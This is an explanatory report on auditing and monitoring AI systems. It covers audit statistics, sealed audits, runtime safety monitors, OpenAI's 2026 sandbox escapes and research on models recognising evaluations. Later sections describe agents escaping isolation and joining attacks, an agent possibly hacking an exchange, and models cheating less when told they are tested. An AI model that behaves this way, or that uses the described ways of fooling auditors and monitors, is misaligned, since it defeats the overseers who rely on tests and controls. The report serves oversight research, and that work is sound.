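A small audit is even harder to pass. With 71 tasks, a perfect score would not be enough. This is useful because under some audit rules a company benefits from supplying less evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an auditor who accepts a company's reported figure unless its error is too large to be sampling noise. When the company cut its sample from 1,000 to 100, the auditor's margin widened from about 3 percentage points to about 10. A company that overstated its figure by five points then passed every audit, until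 the auditor also set a minimum sample size.

The 2.5% limits how often a bad system passes, but how many certified systems are bad also depends on who applies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) makes this point about drug trials, using a model in which companies decide whether to run a trial by comparing its cost with their chance of approval. Suppose a certificate is worth $10 million and an audit costs $100,000. A company whose system fails exactly 5% of the time has a 1.9% chance of passing, worth $190,000, so it should apply. At a failure rate of 6%, the chance drops to 0.2%, worth $20,000, so the company should not apply. A regulator can therefore deter bad applicants by making audits stricter or more expensive, though a high price would also deter small companies with good systems.

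### When real use differs from declared use

Suppose the triage assistant fails on 1% of routine cases and 12% of hard ones. With the declared mixture of 90% routine and 10% hard, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%.

If 40% of the hospital's patients are actually hard cases, the rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%.

This system would pass about 86% of audits that follow the declared mixture, but less than 1% of audits of the hospital's real patients. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the hospital lied, since a bad flu season could also cause it.

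There is a simple limit on how far apart the two rates can be. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be the declared shares of each kind of task, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the real shares, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the failure rates. The gap between the declared and real failure rates is

Σ (*dᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × *pᵢ*.

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the differences between them add up to zero. Subtracting the same number *m* from every failure rate therefore leaves the gap unchanged. If *m* is halfway between the highest and lowest failure rates, no *pᵢ* − *m* is larger than half the spread between them. It follows that

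gap ≤ ½ Σ |*dᵢ* − *rᵢ*| × (*p*max − *p*min).

The first factor is the distance between the mixtures, the share of tasks that would have to change kind to turn one into the other. In the example, the distance is 0.3 and the spread is 11 percentage points, so the gap is at most 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 points. With only two kinds of task, the gap always equals this bound. With more kinds, it is often smaller because some tasks may change to a kind that is about equally hard.

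A reviewer can use this bound without seeing any failures in real use. If the hospital's logs show that a tenth of its patient mix has shifted from some kinds of patient to others, the failure rate has risen by at most 1.1 points. The bound holds only for kinds of task that somebody has tested. If 5% of patients are now children, and nobody tested the assistant on children, it could fail on all of them and add nearly five points to the overall rate.

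### A penalty for misdeclared use

A deployer who wants a certificate has a reason to declare an easy mix of tasks. deVadoss proposes charging deployers afterwards for doing this. An enforcement body, such as a cloud platform or an app store, would record which kinds of task actually arrive and compare them with the declaration.

The charge uses a quadratic score. For each task, the enforcement body assigns 1 to the kind that arrived and 0 to every other kind, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the declared shares. If the hospital declared 90% routine and 10% hard, a routine patient scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a hard one scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. If the actual mix is 60% routine and 40% hard, the average score is 0.66, whereas an honest declaration would have averaged 0.48. The difference of 0.18 is the sum of the squared errors in the two declared shares, so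 an honest declaration always gives the lowest average score.

However, no finite penalty makes a deployer completely honest. The extra penalty for a small lie grows with the square of its size, while the improvement in the chance of passing grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small enough lie always benefits the deployer more than it hurts. If the penalty weight, which multiplies the score, is ten times the value of the certificate, the hospital would do best to declare about 39.5% hard cases instead of 40%. This understates the failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a regulator could reasonably tolerate it.

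deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of task. Most had a true failure rate above 5%. When deployers could misdeclare their use for free, those bad deployments won a certificate with probability 0.457. With a penalty weight of ten, the figure fell to 0.002, about the same as with honest declarations. About 12% of all the deployers still shaded their declarations, but too little to matter.

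Under the proposed penalty, even an honest hospital scores 0.48, so at a weight of ten it would pay nearly five times what the certificate is worth. The simulation could not reveal this flaw because its deployers could not opt out. The enforcement body could fix it by charging only for the excess over the score of the mixture it observed. That score does not depend on the declaration, so the incentive to be honest would stay the same.

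Someone also has to decide which cases count as hard. If the hospital does this itself, it can relabel its patients to fit the declaration.

### How a sealed audit works

An audit with the right mixture of cases can still mislead if the system or the company behind it knows which cases the auditor will check. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found, which avoided the cost of checking adverts systematically.

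AI models can also sometimes recognise a test without any help from the company. The *sealed audit* is deVadoss's answer to both problems. It takes its sample from real use and keeps the selection secret:

1. Before the first task arrives, the auditor picks at random which tasks to check, for example 400 of the next 20,000.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the list but prevents the auditor from changing it later.
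3. The system handles all 20,000 tasks as usual.
4. Independent judges decide which of the 400 chosen tasks were failures.
5. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.
6. The system passes if it failed on at most 11 of the 400.

The system cannot behave better on the tasks chosen for the audit, because it cannot observe anything that distinguishes them from the rest. Committing to the tasks in advance also protects the deployer, because the auditor cannot pick out the failures after seeing the results.

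To estimate the benefit, deVadoss assumed that a system fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. A system that really fails 6% of the time then appears to fail only 2.4% of the time if it recognises every test. The table shows the probability that an ordinary audit wrongly certifies a system:

| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises half | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.743 |
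| 8% | Below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| 10% | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.122 |

Under the sealed audit, the probabilities in the "recognises no tests" column apply however good the system is at spotting tests. At a true failure rate of 6%, sealing the audit cuts the risk from as much as 0.743 to 0.002.

The sealed audit hides which tasks the auditor will check, but the published commitment reveals roughly when. At 2,000 patients a week, the hospital's audit would last ten weeks, and staff could take extra care until it ended. Burnat and Davidson simulated a similar problem, in which a company reported its results 12 times and faced four audits. A company that knew the dates and was honest only on those dates always escaped detection. When the auditor kept the dates private, it caught two simple strategies, overstating every time and guessing the dates, in all 30 runs. A hospital's auditor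 could get a similar benefit by spreading the sealed sample over the whole life of the certificate. In practice, Brundage and colleagues found that frontier developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information.

A sealed audit also requires putting the system into real use before anyone has certified it. If the triage assistant fails 5.4% of the time, it will fail 1,080 times in 20,000 patients. The hospital could protect patients by running the assistant without showing nurses its suggestions, but the audit would then measure only the suggestions and not how nurses use them.

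### Why an overall audit can miss a small group

Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of most patients but on 15% of a group that makes up 1% of them, such as people who speak a rare language. Because the overall rate is only 2.13%, deVadoss calculates that an audit of 400 cases passes the system with probability 0.849. The failure rate for the group is three times the threshold, but the audit includes only about four of its members, and more than half the time it would find no failures among them. A larger overall audit makes this worse because it gives the auditor more confidence that the *average* rate is low. With 1,600 cases, the system is almost certain to pass.

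A separate guarantee for the group requires a separate test. If the assistant fails on 2% of the group, the auditor needs 312 cases from the group for an 80% chance of certifying the assistant for it. Since the group is 1% of patients, an audit that samples all patients at the same rate needs 31,200 cases. An auditor who can identify the group from patient records could judge only the 312, but would still have to wait about 16 weeks for them to arrive.

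The auditor needs more cases per group as the number of groups grows, because each extra test is another chance to pass a bad system by luck. With ten groups, the auditor could divide the 2.5% error level equally between them. Each group would then need at least 117 cases, up from 72, even if the system never failed. The auditor also has to name the groups in advance, or the deployer could choose those on which the system happened to do well.

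Showing that a group is failing takes much less evidence than guaranteeing that it is not. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the auditor search for weak groups and stop at any time. The method works like a series of bets. An auditor who suspects that a group fails 15% of the time, when the limit is 5%, starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89. If no group fails more than 5% of the time, the stake has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40, even if the auditor switches between groups. An auditor whose stake reaches 40 can therefore report a failing group.

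Four failures in the first ten cases would be enough for the auditor to reach a conclusion. If the true failure rate were 15%, the auditor would need roughly 50 to 60 cases on average. Zhou and colleagues sometimes needed only about 20 in their experiments. But a search that finds no weak group is reassuring only if the auditor was capable of finding any that existed.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that a group with only a few members may never provide conclusive evidence of unfair treatment, however large the disparity looks. For such groups, a safety case has to rely on something other than statistics, such as a rule that a nurse assesses their members without the AI assistant.

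### What the simulations take for granted

All of deVadoss's figures come from calculations and simulations, with no AI model or real deployment, so they show how well the methods work if certain conditions hold. Nobody can assess the penalty unless someone independent can observe the real traffic. The sealed audit requires that independent judges can tell afterwards whether each outcome was a failure, and that the system cannot detect their work while it is deciding.

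Independent judgement is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A hospital may not learn for days whether a patient's triage was right, and doctors may disagree even then. The simulations assume that judges never make mistakes. If judges miss three failures in ten, a true failure rate of 6% looks like 4.2%, and the system passes 8.7% of the time. Missing this many failures would weaken the audit as much as a system that recognised half of its tests. If judges instead count 1% of successes as failures, a good system with a true failure rate of 2% passes less than half the time, rather than 89%.

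deVadoss leaves two attacks unanswered. A deployer who controls the judges can simply have them overlook failures. The other problem is that a system can change its own traffic. If the triage assistant is quick with routine cases, for example, nearby clinics might start sending the hospital only their difficult ones. The mixture would then differ from the declared one because of the system, and the penalty would charge the hospital for a change it may not have foreseen.

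A deployer can also exploit the definition of failure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies online platforms that must keep a published harm score below a limit. A platform can replace a harmful post with a paraphrase that the scoring software rates as milder, which lowers the score without reducing the harm. The paper proposes grouping posts that mean the same thing and giving every post in a group the worst score found in that group.

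In a synthetic example, a reworded harmful post scores as little as 0.10, but every group of harmful posts contains a version that scores at least 0.85. Limiting the average score to 0.20 guarantees that at most 23.5% of what users see is harmful under the repaired measure, but guarantees nothing under the original. The auditor of a triage assistant could apply the same idea by treating "not urgent" and "can probably wait" as the same advice.

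### When the company knows that an auditor is asking

Many auditors cannot sample real traffic and have to send the company questions instead. The company can then give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. Most research on this problem concerns fairness, for example whether a model approves loans for men and women at the same rate.

A company may need to change only a few answers to deceive an auditor. If the auditor asks about 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues point out that if the gap between the two rates is one point over the permitted limit, the company can hide the excess by changing two answers.

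Choosing audit questions more carefully may not help. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. The answers an auditor already has do not limit how such a model could answer other questions. Large modern models are nearly this flexible.

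An auditor can instead compare the company's answers with cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows which cases and answers the auditor has, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. Keeping the auditor's data private helps, but honest models also make mistakes, and a company can hide false answers among them. In the paper's experiments, honest models got about 10–20% of the auditor's cases wrong, and a dishonest company could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. Raising the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 removed the room to cheat on only one task, recognising whether a person in a photo was smiling.

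Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions among many others. The company first answers a large set of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them with a cryptographic method that does not reveal to the company which ones. To cheat, the company would have to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes it more likely to change one that the auditor can check. With 50 checkable cases, the calculated chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90% for a model of criminal reoffending audited for racial disparity. For a hate-speech model, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

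This method resembles a sealed audit, except that the company knows every answer in the set is for an auditor, so it could use a different model for the whole set. A sealed audit avoids this by checking what real users received, but it requires access to their cases, which the company may refuse or privacy law may prohibit.

Cryptography can also prove that the model in the audit is the one customers use. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that this proof is not enough if the company sees the test data before it finishes the model. They built training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit cases and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

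The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases. The auditor also needs new cases for each audit. If the triage hospital's auditor reused January's cases in July, the supplier could have trained its new model on them.

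## How are assumptions monitored after approval?

An audit describes a system during the weeks when the auditor took the sample. After that, somebody has to keep checking whether the conditions behind the result still hold until the certificate expires. Researchers have studied this much less than testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents, of which 105 mainly concerned how agents behave and only 14 mainly concerned whether evidence stays valid over time. Many of the methods below therefore come from robotics and automated driving.

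### From assumption to monitor

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that engineers update from operating data. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store to describe how the updating could work. They attach two kinds of monitor to the claims in the case.

An *assumption monitor* checks one stated condition, such as one on a robot's sensor data. Its identifier links a claim in the safety case to the robot's logs. If the condition fails, the software marks the claim as "reopened" and attaches the log entry, and the claim no longer counts as shown.

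A *confidence monitor* tracks a score for how well the evidence supports a claim, and reopens the claim if the score drops below a threshold, such as 0.95. It can catch problems that the declared assumptions don't cover. In the triage hospital, a check on the model's version number would be an assumption monitor. If nurses began to overrule the assistant more often while every declared assumption still held, only a confidence monitor would reopen the claim that the assistant's suggestions are safe.

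Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that writes the case before deployment, so the monitors are still a design.

### Safety performance indicators

Automated driving already has a standard form for such monitors. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a *safety performance indicator* as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. This link distinguishes the indicator from an ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time.

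Lagging indicators measure harm or near-harm that has already happened, such as accidents or occasions when a human driver had to take over. Leading indicators, such as the number of objects that the software classified with low confidence, give earlier warning. For the triage assistant, the share of outputs that nurses confirm in under five seconds is a leading indicator, and the number of patients who collapse in the waiting room is a lagging one. The leading indicator is useful only if hasty confirmation leads to harm, which is a further assumption.

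### Updating confidence in a claim

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how an indicator could change the confidence score. Subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it,

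belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. As evidence accumulates, uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

The team applied this to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. The team then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test images might not represent real roads. In a driving simulator, the monitor recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. After every ten frames, it turned the counts into an opinion about the indicator and updated the opinion about the claim:

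new opinion = ¬*I* ⊠ (*C* ⊕ *I*),

where *C* is the old opinion about the claim and *I* is the opinion about the indicator. The symbol ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old. The symbol ⊠ then refutes the claim at once, by moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence that the indicator was violated (¬*I*).

Suppose the claim starts with 17 observations for it and one against, and the next window contains two violations in ten frames. Disbelief in the indicator is 2 ÷ 12, so this example assumes the rule moves a sixth of the belief.

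| Stage | Belief from counting alone | Belief with immediate refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| After a window with two violations | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| After one clean window | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| After four clean windows | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The difference between counting alone and immediate refutation grows with the amount of evidence. With all 2,440 test cones as evidence, two bad frames would barely change belief under counting alone, whereas immediate refutation would cut it from 0.96 to 0.80. Restoring belief would then take nearly 9,000 clean frames, unless engineers gave old evidence less weight.

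In the simulations, belief in the claim fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and then recovered slowly. It rose during a stretch without violations. A short night-time drive supplied too little evidence to settle the claim. These results show that the rule behaves as intended, but the team did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

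The method also treats each window as independent, but consecutive windows can show much the same scene, so uncertainty may shrink faster than it should. More importantly, the simulator had the position of every cone, while a real car has no record of the cones it has missed.

### A separate estimate for each situation

A single score can look healthy while the system fails in one kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested the method on stored road images, using a detector that looks for people among other objects:

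| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

Only 22 cases occurred in fog at dawn or dusk, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even 44% is far below 65%, so the engineers have good reason to keep the system out of such fog while they collect more data.

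The software may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain, CUBICS counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. Systematic mistakes about the situation are a bigger problem. Herd and colleagues found that assigning evidence to the wrong situation made rare situations look safer, but they concluded that this mainly reduces the method's advantage over a single estimate. That conclusion seems to understate the problem for the rarest situations. On their figures, wrongly assigning just 5% of the clear-day cases to fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimate for that fog from 25% to about 61%, almost hiding the weakness.

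CUBICS has no immediate penalty, so it reacts to violations more slowly than the cone monitor, but it shows where the system is weak.

### How long an alarm takes

How quickly an alarm goes off depends heavily on how much worse the system has become. deVadoss simulated 2,000 deployments of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through, the failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8%.

| New failure rate | Deployments in which the alarm went off | Average delay | Failures without a monitor | Failures with a monitor |
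|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 55 tasks | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| 8% | 45% | 490 tasks | 100.2 | 84.1 |

A rise in the failure rate to 8% is harder to detect than a rise to 20% because 8% is closer to the permitted 5%. On average, each task performed at the 8% rate provides about a seventeenth as much evidence that the limit has been exceeded as a task performed at the 20% rate.

The simulated monitor registered each failure immediately. In a hospital that triages 2,000 patients a week, 55 patients arrive in about five hours, and a 20% failure rate would mean 11 failures in that time. If doctors needed a week to confirm whether each decision was right, about 400 more failures would occur before the alarm. When outcomes take this long to confirm, the hospital also needs leading indicators.

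### Established, violated or unknown

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken or may not cover the problem. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) therefore argues that monitors should report each assumption as established, violated or unknown. An assumption is unknown when the evidence about it is missing, out of date, ambiguous or from an unauthenticated source. The absence of alarms counts as proof that an assumption holds only after someone has shown that the monitor would have caught any violation.

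deVadoss's smaller rise shows why. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its assistant's failure rate has risen to 8%. After 1,000 more patients without an alarm, the chance is still about 12%, because the monitor misses such a rise more than half the time.

*SimVerity* (2026), an audit method for AI agents that move from simulation to physical use, has a similar set of outcomes: clear, abstain and escalate. The auditor abstains if the evidence does not qualify, and reports how often this happened. Otherwise, an auditor could make the audit appear accurate by quietly discarding the difficult trials.

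An assumption can fail moments after it is established. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to delete duplicate patient records on the assumption that a backup exists, and software checks the backup every hour. If the backup fails at 10:05 and the agent deletes a record at 10:10, the check at 11:00 comes too late. Checking every minute would make this less likely but not rule it out. Gopinath concludes that periodic monitoring alone cannot protect an irreversible act if the assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before the act.

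The engineers need an argument that covers the time between checks. They could combine the check and the deletion in one indivisible step, or show that the backup cannot fail in that time. They could also make the deletion reversible by keeping the deleted records for a day.

### OpenAI's broken isolation assumption

OpenAI tested unreleased models on the assumption that agents in its isolated environments could not get unauthorised access to the internet. This assumption failed in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions online.

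OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. For the unmonitored runs, a lack of alerts did not show whether the isolation assumption held.

OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

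OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and redesigned its network controls so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

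The isolation assumption failed again on 20 September, when an agent under test sent queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI had therefore also assumed that an alarm would stop the run, and this assumption needed testing as much as the isolation did.

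OpenAI paused training a second time. According to Kahn, it said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own controls. The research organisation Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend as the September incident.

OpenAI has since described a central stop system in *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the stop system itself goes down. Under the August timetable, detection and human review could take an hour before that decision. OpenAI has removed this wait for one kind of breach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

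### Responding to a failed assumption

The deployer can respond in four main ways, often in combination:

| Response | When it suits | Example for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The problem affects only some uses | Staff stop using it at night |
| Fall back | A tested alternative is ready | The hospital returns to the previous model version |
| Withdraw | Nobody knows how far the problem extends | Nurses work without it |
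| Re-review | The old evidence may no longer apply | The hospital repeats the affected tests |

Gopinath warns that the fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, if the hospital suspects that its supplier is misreporting model versions, it cannot safely return to an earlier version from the same supplier.

Withdrawing an AI system also adds human work, which a regulator would miss by counting only failures. In deVadoss's simulation, the human fallback fails 1% of the time. If the AI's failure rate has risen to 8%, withdrawing it prevents seven failures per 100 tasks, but this is worthwhile only if the extra human work on each task costs less than 7% of the cost of a failure. When the extra work was set at 10% of the cost of a failure, the monitored arrangement prevented failures but was worse overall.

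Frequent switching can be disruptive too. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period. Waiting suits gradual decline but would be dangerous for an assumption such as network isolation, where a single violation can do serious harm.

A re-review need not start from the beginning. In the framework from Abeywickrama and colleagues, engineers collect the logs, incident reports and reopened claims, then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim already has an estimate of the resources needed to produce new evidence. The engineers use that estimate and the claim's importance for safety to decide which claims to recheck first and whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

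### What repeated re-certification does to error rates

A company that loses its certificate will usually fix the system and apply again. Repeated applications make lucky passes more likely, as testing many groups does. deVadoss simulated 24 successive applications, each with an audit of 400 tasks. On average, 70% of the applications were for good systems, which failed 2% of the time. The rest were for systems that failed exactly 5% of the time, just too often to deserve a certificate.

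With a 5% error level, such a system has a 3.6% chance of passing a single audit. Over the seven or so bad applications in a typical sequence, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.964⁷ ≈ 23%.

A regulator can limit this by halving the permitted error level at each application. It can also use *alpha-investing*, which gives the company an error budget that shrinks with each failed audit and grows with each certificate.

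| Error level | Good systems certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate | False certificates as a share of all (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Halved every time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving the level protects the public best, but hardly any good system could pass after the fifteenth application. deVadoss favours alpha-investing for keeping good systems certified, but in this simulation it did slightly worse than a fixed level on all three measures. The advantage of alpha-investing is that its guarantee does not depend on who applies. A company that kept resubmitting one bad system at a fixed level would have a 77% chance of at least one certificate after 40 attempts, whereas under alpha-investing each failure would reduce its remaining budget.

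These error rates were a problem only for borderline systems. When the bad systems failed 8% of the time, almost none passed under any of the three rules. A company could still get around a strict budget by splitting one deployment into several, each with its own budget, so deVadoss would set one budget for the whole company and let the company divide it.

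## What can behaviour alone not confirm?

An auditor needs only a few hundred cases to test whether a system fails less than 5% of the time. Many high-risk uses require a far lower failure rate, and some safety claims concern what a model would do in situations it has not yet met. More testing could in principle confirm a very low failure rate, but it may not reveal a hidden aim, because a model that conceals one may pass any number of tests.

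### How many clean trials does a rare failure need?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the reviewer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 2,000 patients a week |
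|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | A week and a half |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 29 years |

A single failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure on record, the reviewer needs about 4,700 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. This kind of testing is impractical for catastrophes. Confirming Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target, a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

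Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic version of this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), with aircraft software as a main example. They also showed how little a clean record predicts. If a reviewer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and so treats every rate as equally likely, the chance that *n* clean trials will be followed by another *n* is

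(*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1),

or about one half. A triage assistant with 3,000 clean cases behind it would have roughly even odds of getting through the next 3,000.

Reviewers need fewer test cases if they know something about how the system fails. Suppose dangerous errors occur only with chest pain, which accounts for 1% of patients. An overall error rate of one in 10,000 is then a rate of one in 100 among those patients, and 300 chest-pain cases without a dangerous error would be enough to rule it out, instead of 30,000 ordinary cases. But the hospital has to justify the assumption that these errors occur only with chest pain, and it cannot do that by testing chest-pain patients.

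Engineers can also put a simpler safeguard around the system. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 cases, and a rule-based check misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million cases. The hospital could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, although testing the check would require 3,000 dangerous answers. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the assistant and the check fail independently, and an unusual set of symptoms might well cause both to fail.

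Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend this kind of design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025). Engineers normally justify trust in a critical component by understanding almost everything about how it behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They would therefore rely on the AI as little as possible and guard it with components that engineers can verify. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites their work to support its view that black-box tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment.

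The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers break this assumption because they search for inputs that make a safeguard fail and then reuse them. A safeguard that fails on one in a million random requests could fail every time after an attacker finds the right request.

### Why can a hidden aim leave no trace?

Passing tests is evidence that a model has no hidden harmful aim only to the extent that a model with such an aim would reveal it in those tests. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. If such a model would reveal its aim in one test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests lower the chance to about 0.5%. If it would never reveal its aim in tests, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests it passes.

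Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, so a few incidents can change an assessment that rests on thousands of clean tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A sealed audit partly avoids the problem of a model behaving well only when it is checked, because the model has no information about which real tasks an auditor will check. The audit still covers only situations that arise while it runs. A coding agent that would sabotage its employer only if it gained access to a particular server will look harmless until it has that access.

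### Do models recognise tests, and do they act on it?

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of chats and coding sessions came from an evaluation or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

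These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but that holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend partly on the style of the text. All the models rated text written by Claude as more like real use than text from its competitors, so changing the mix of records can change which model appears most aware.

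Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether models do so conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention that they are being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

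Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task they could cheat on, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
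| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An obvious test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores how clearly the model's awareness of being tested led to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge saw such a link in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This does not contradict Knecht and colleagues, who studied awareness that the models put into words. The internal readings can also detect awareness that a model does not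 state.

Anthropic's figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises the company for offering almost no estimate of this. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or break a rule because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real. If it mistook real use for a simulation, it could do real damage.

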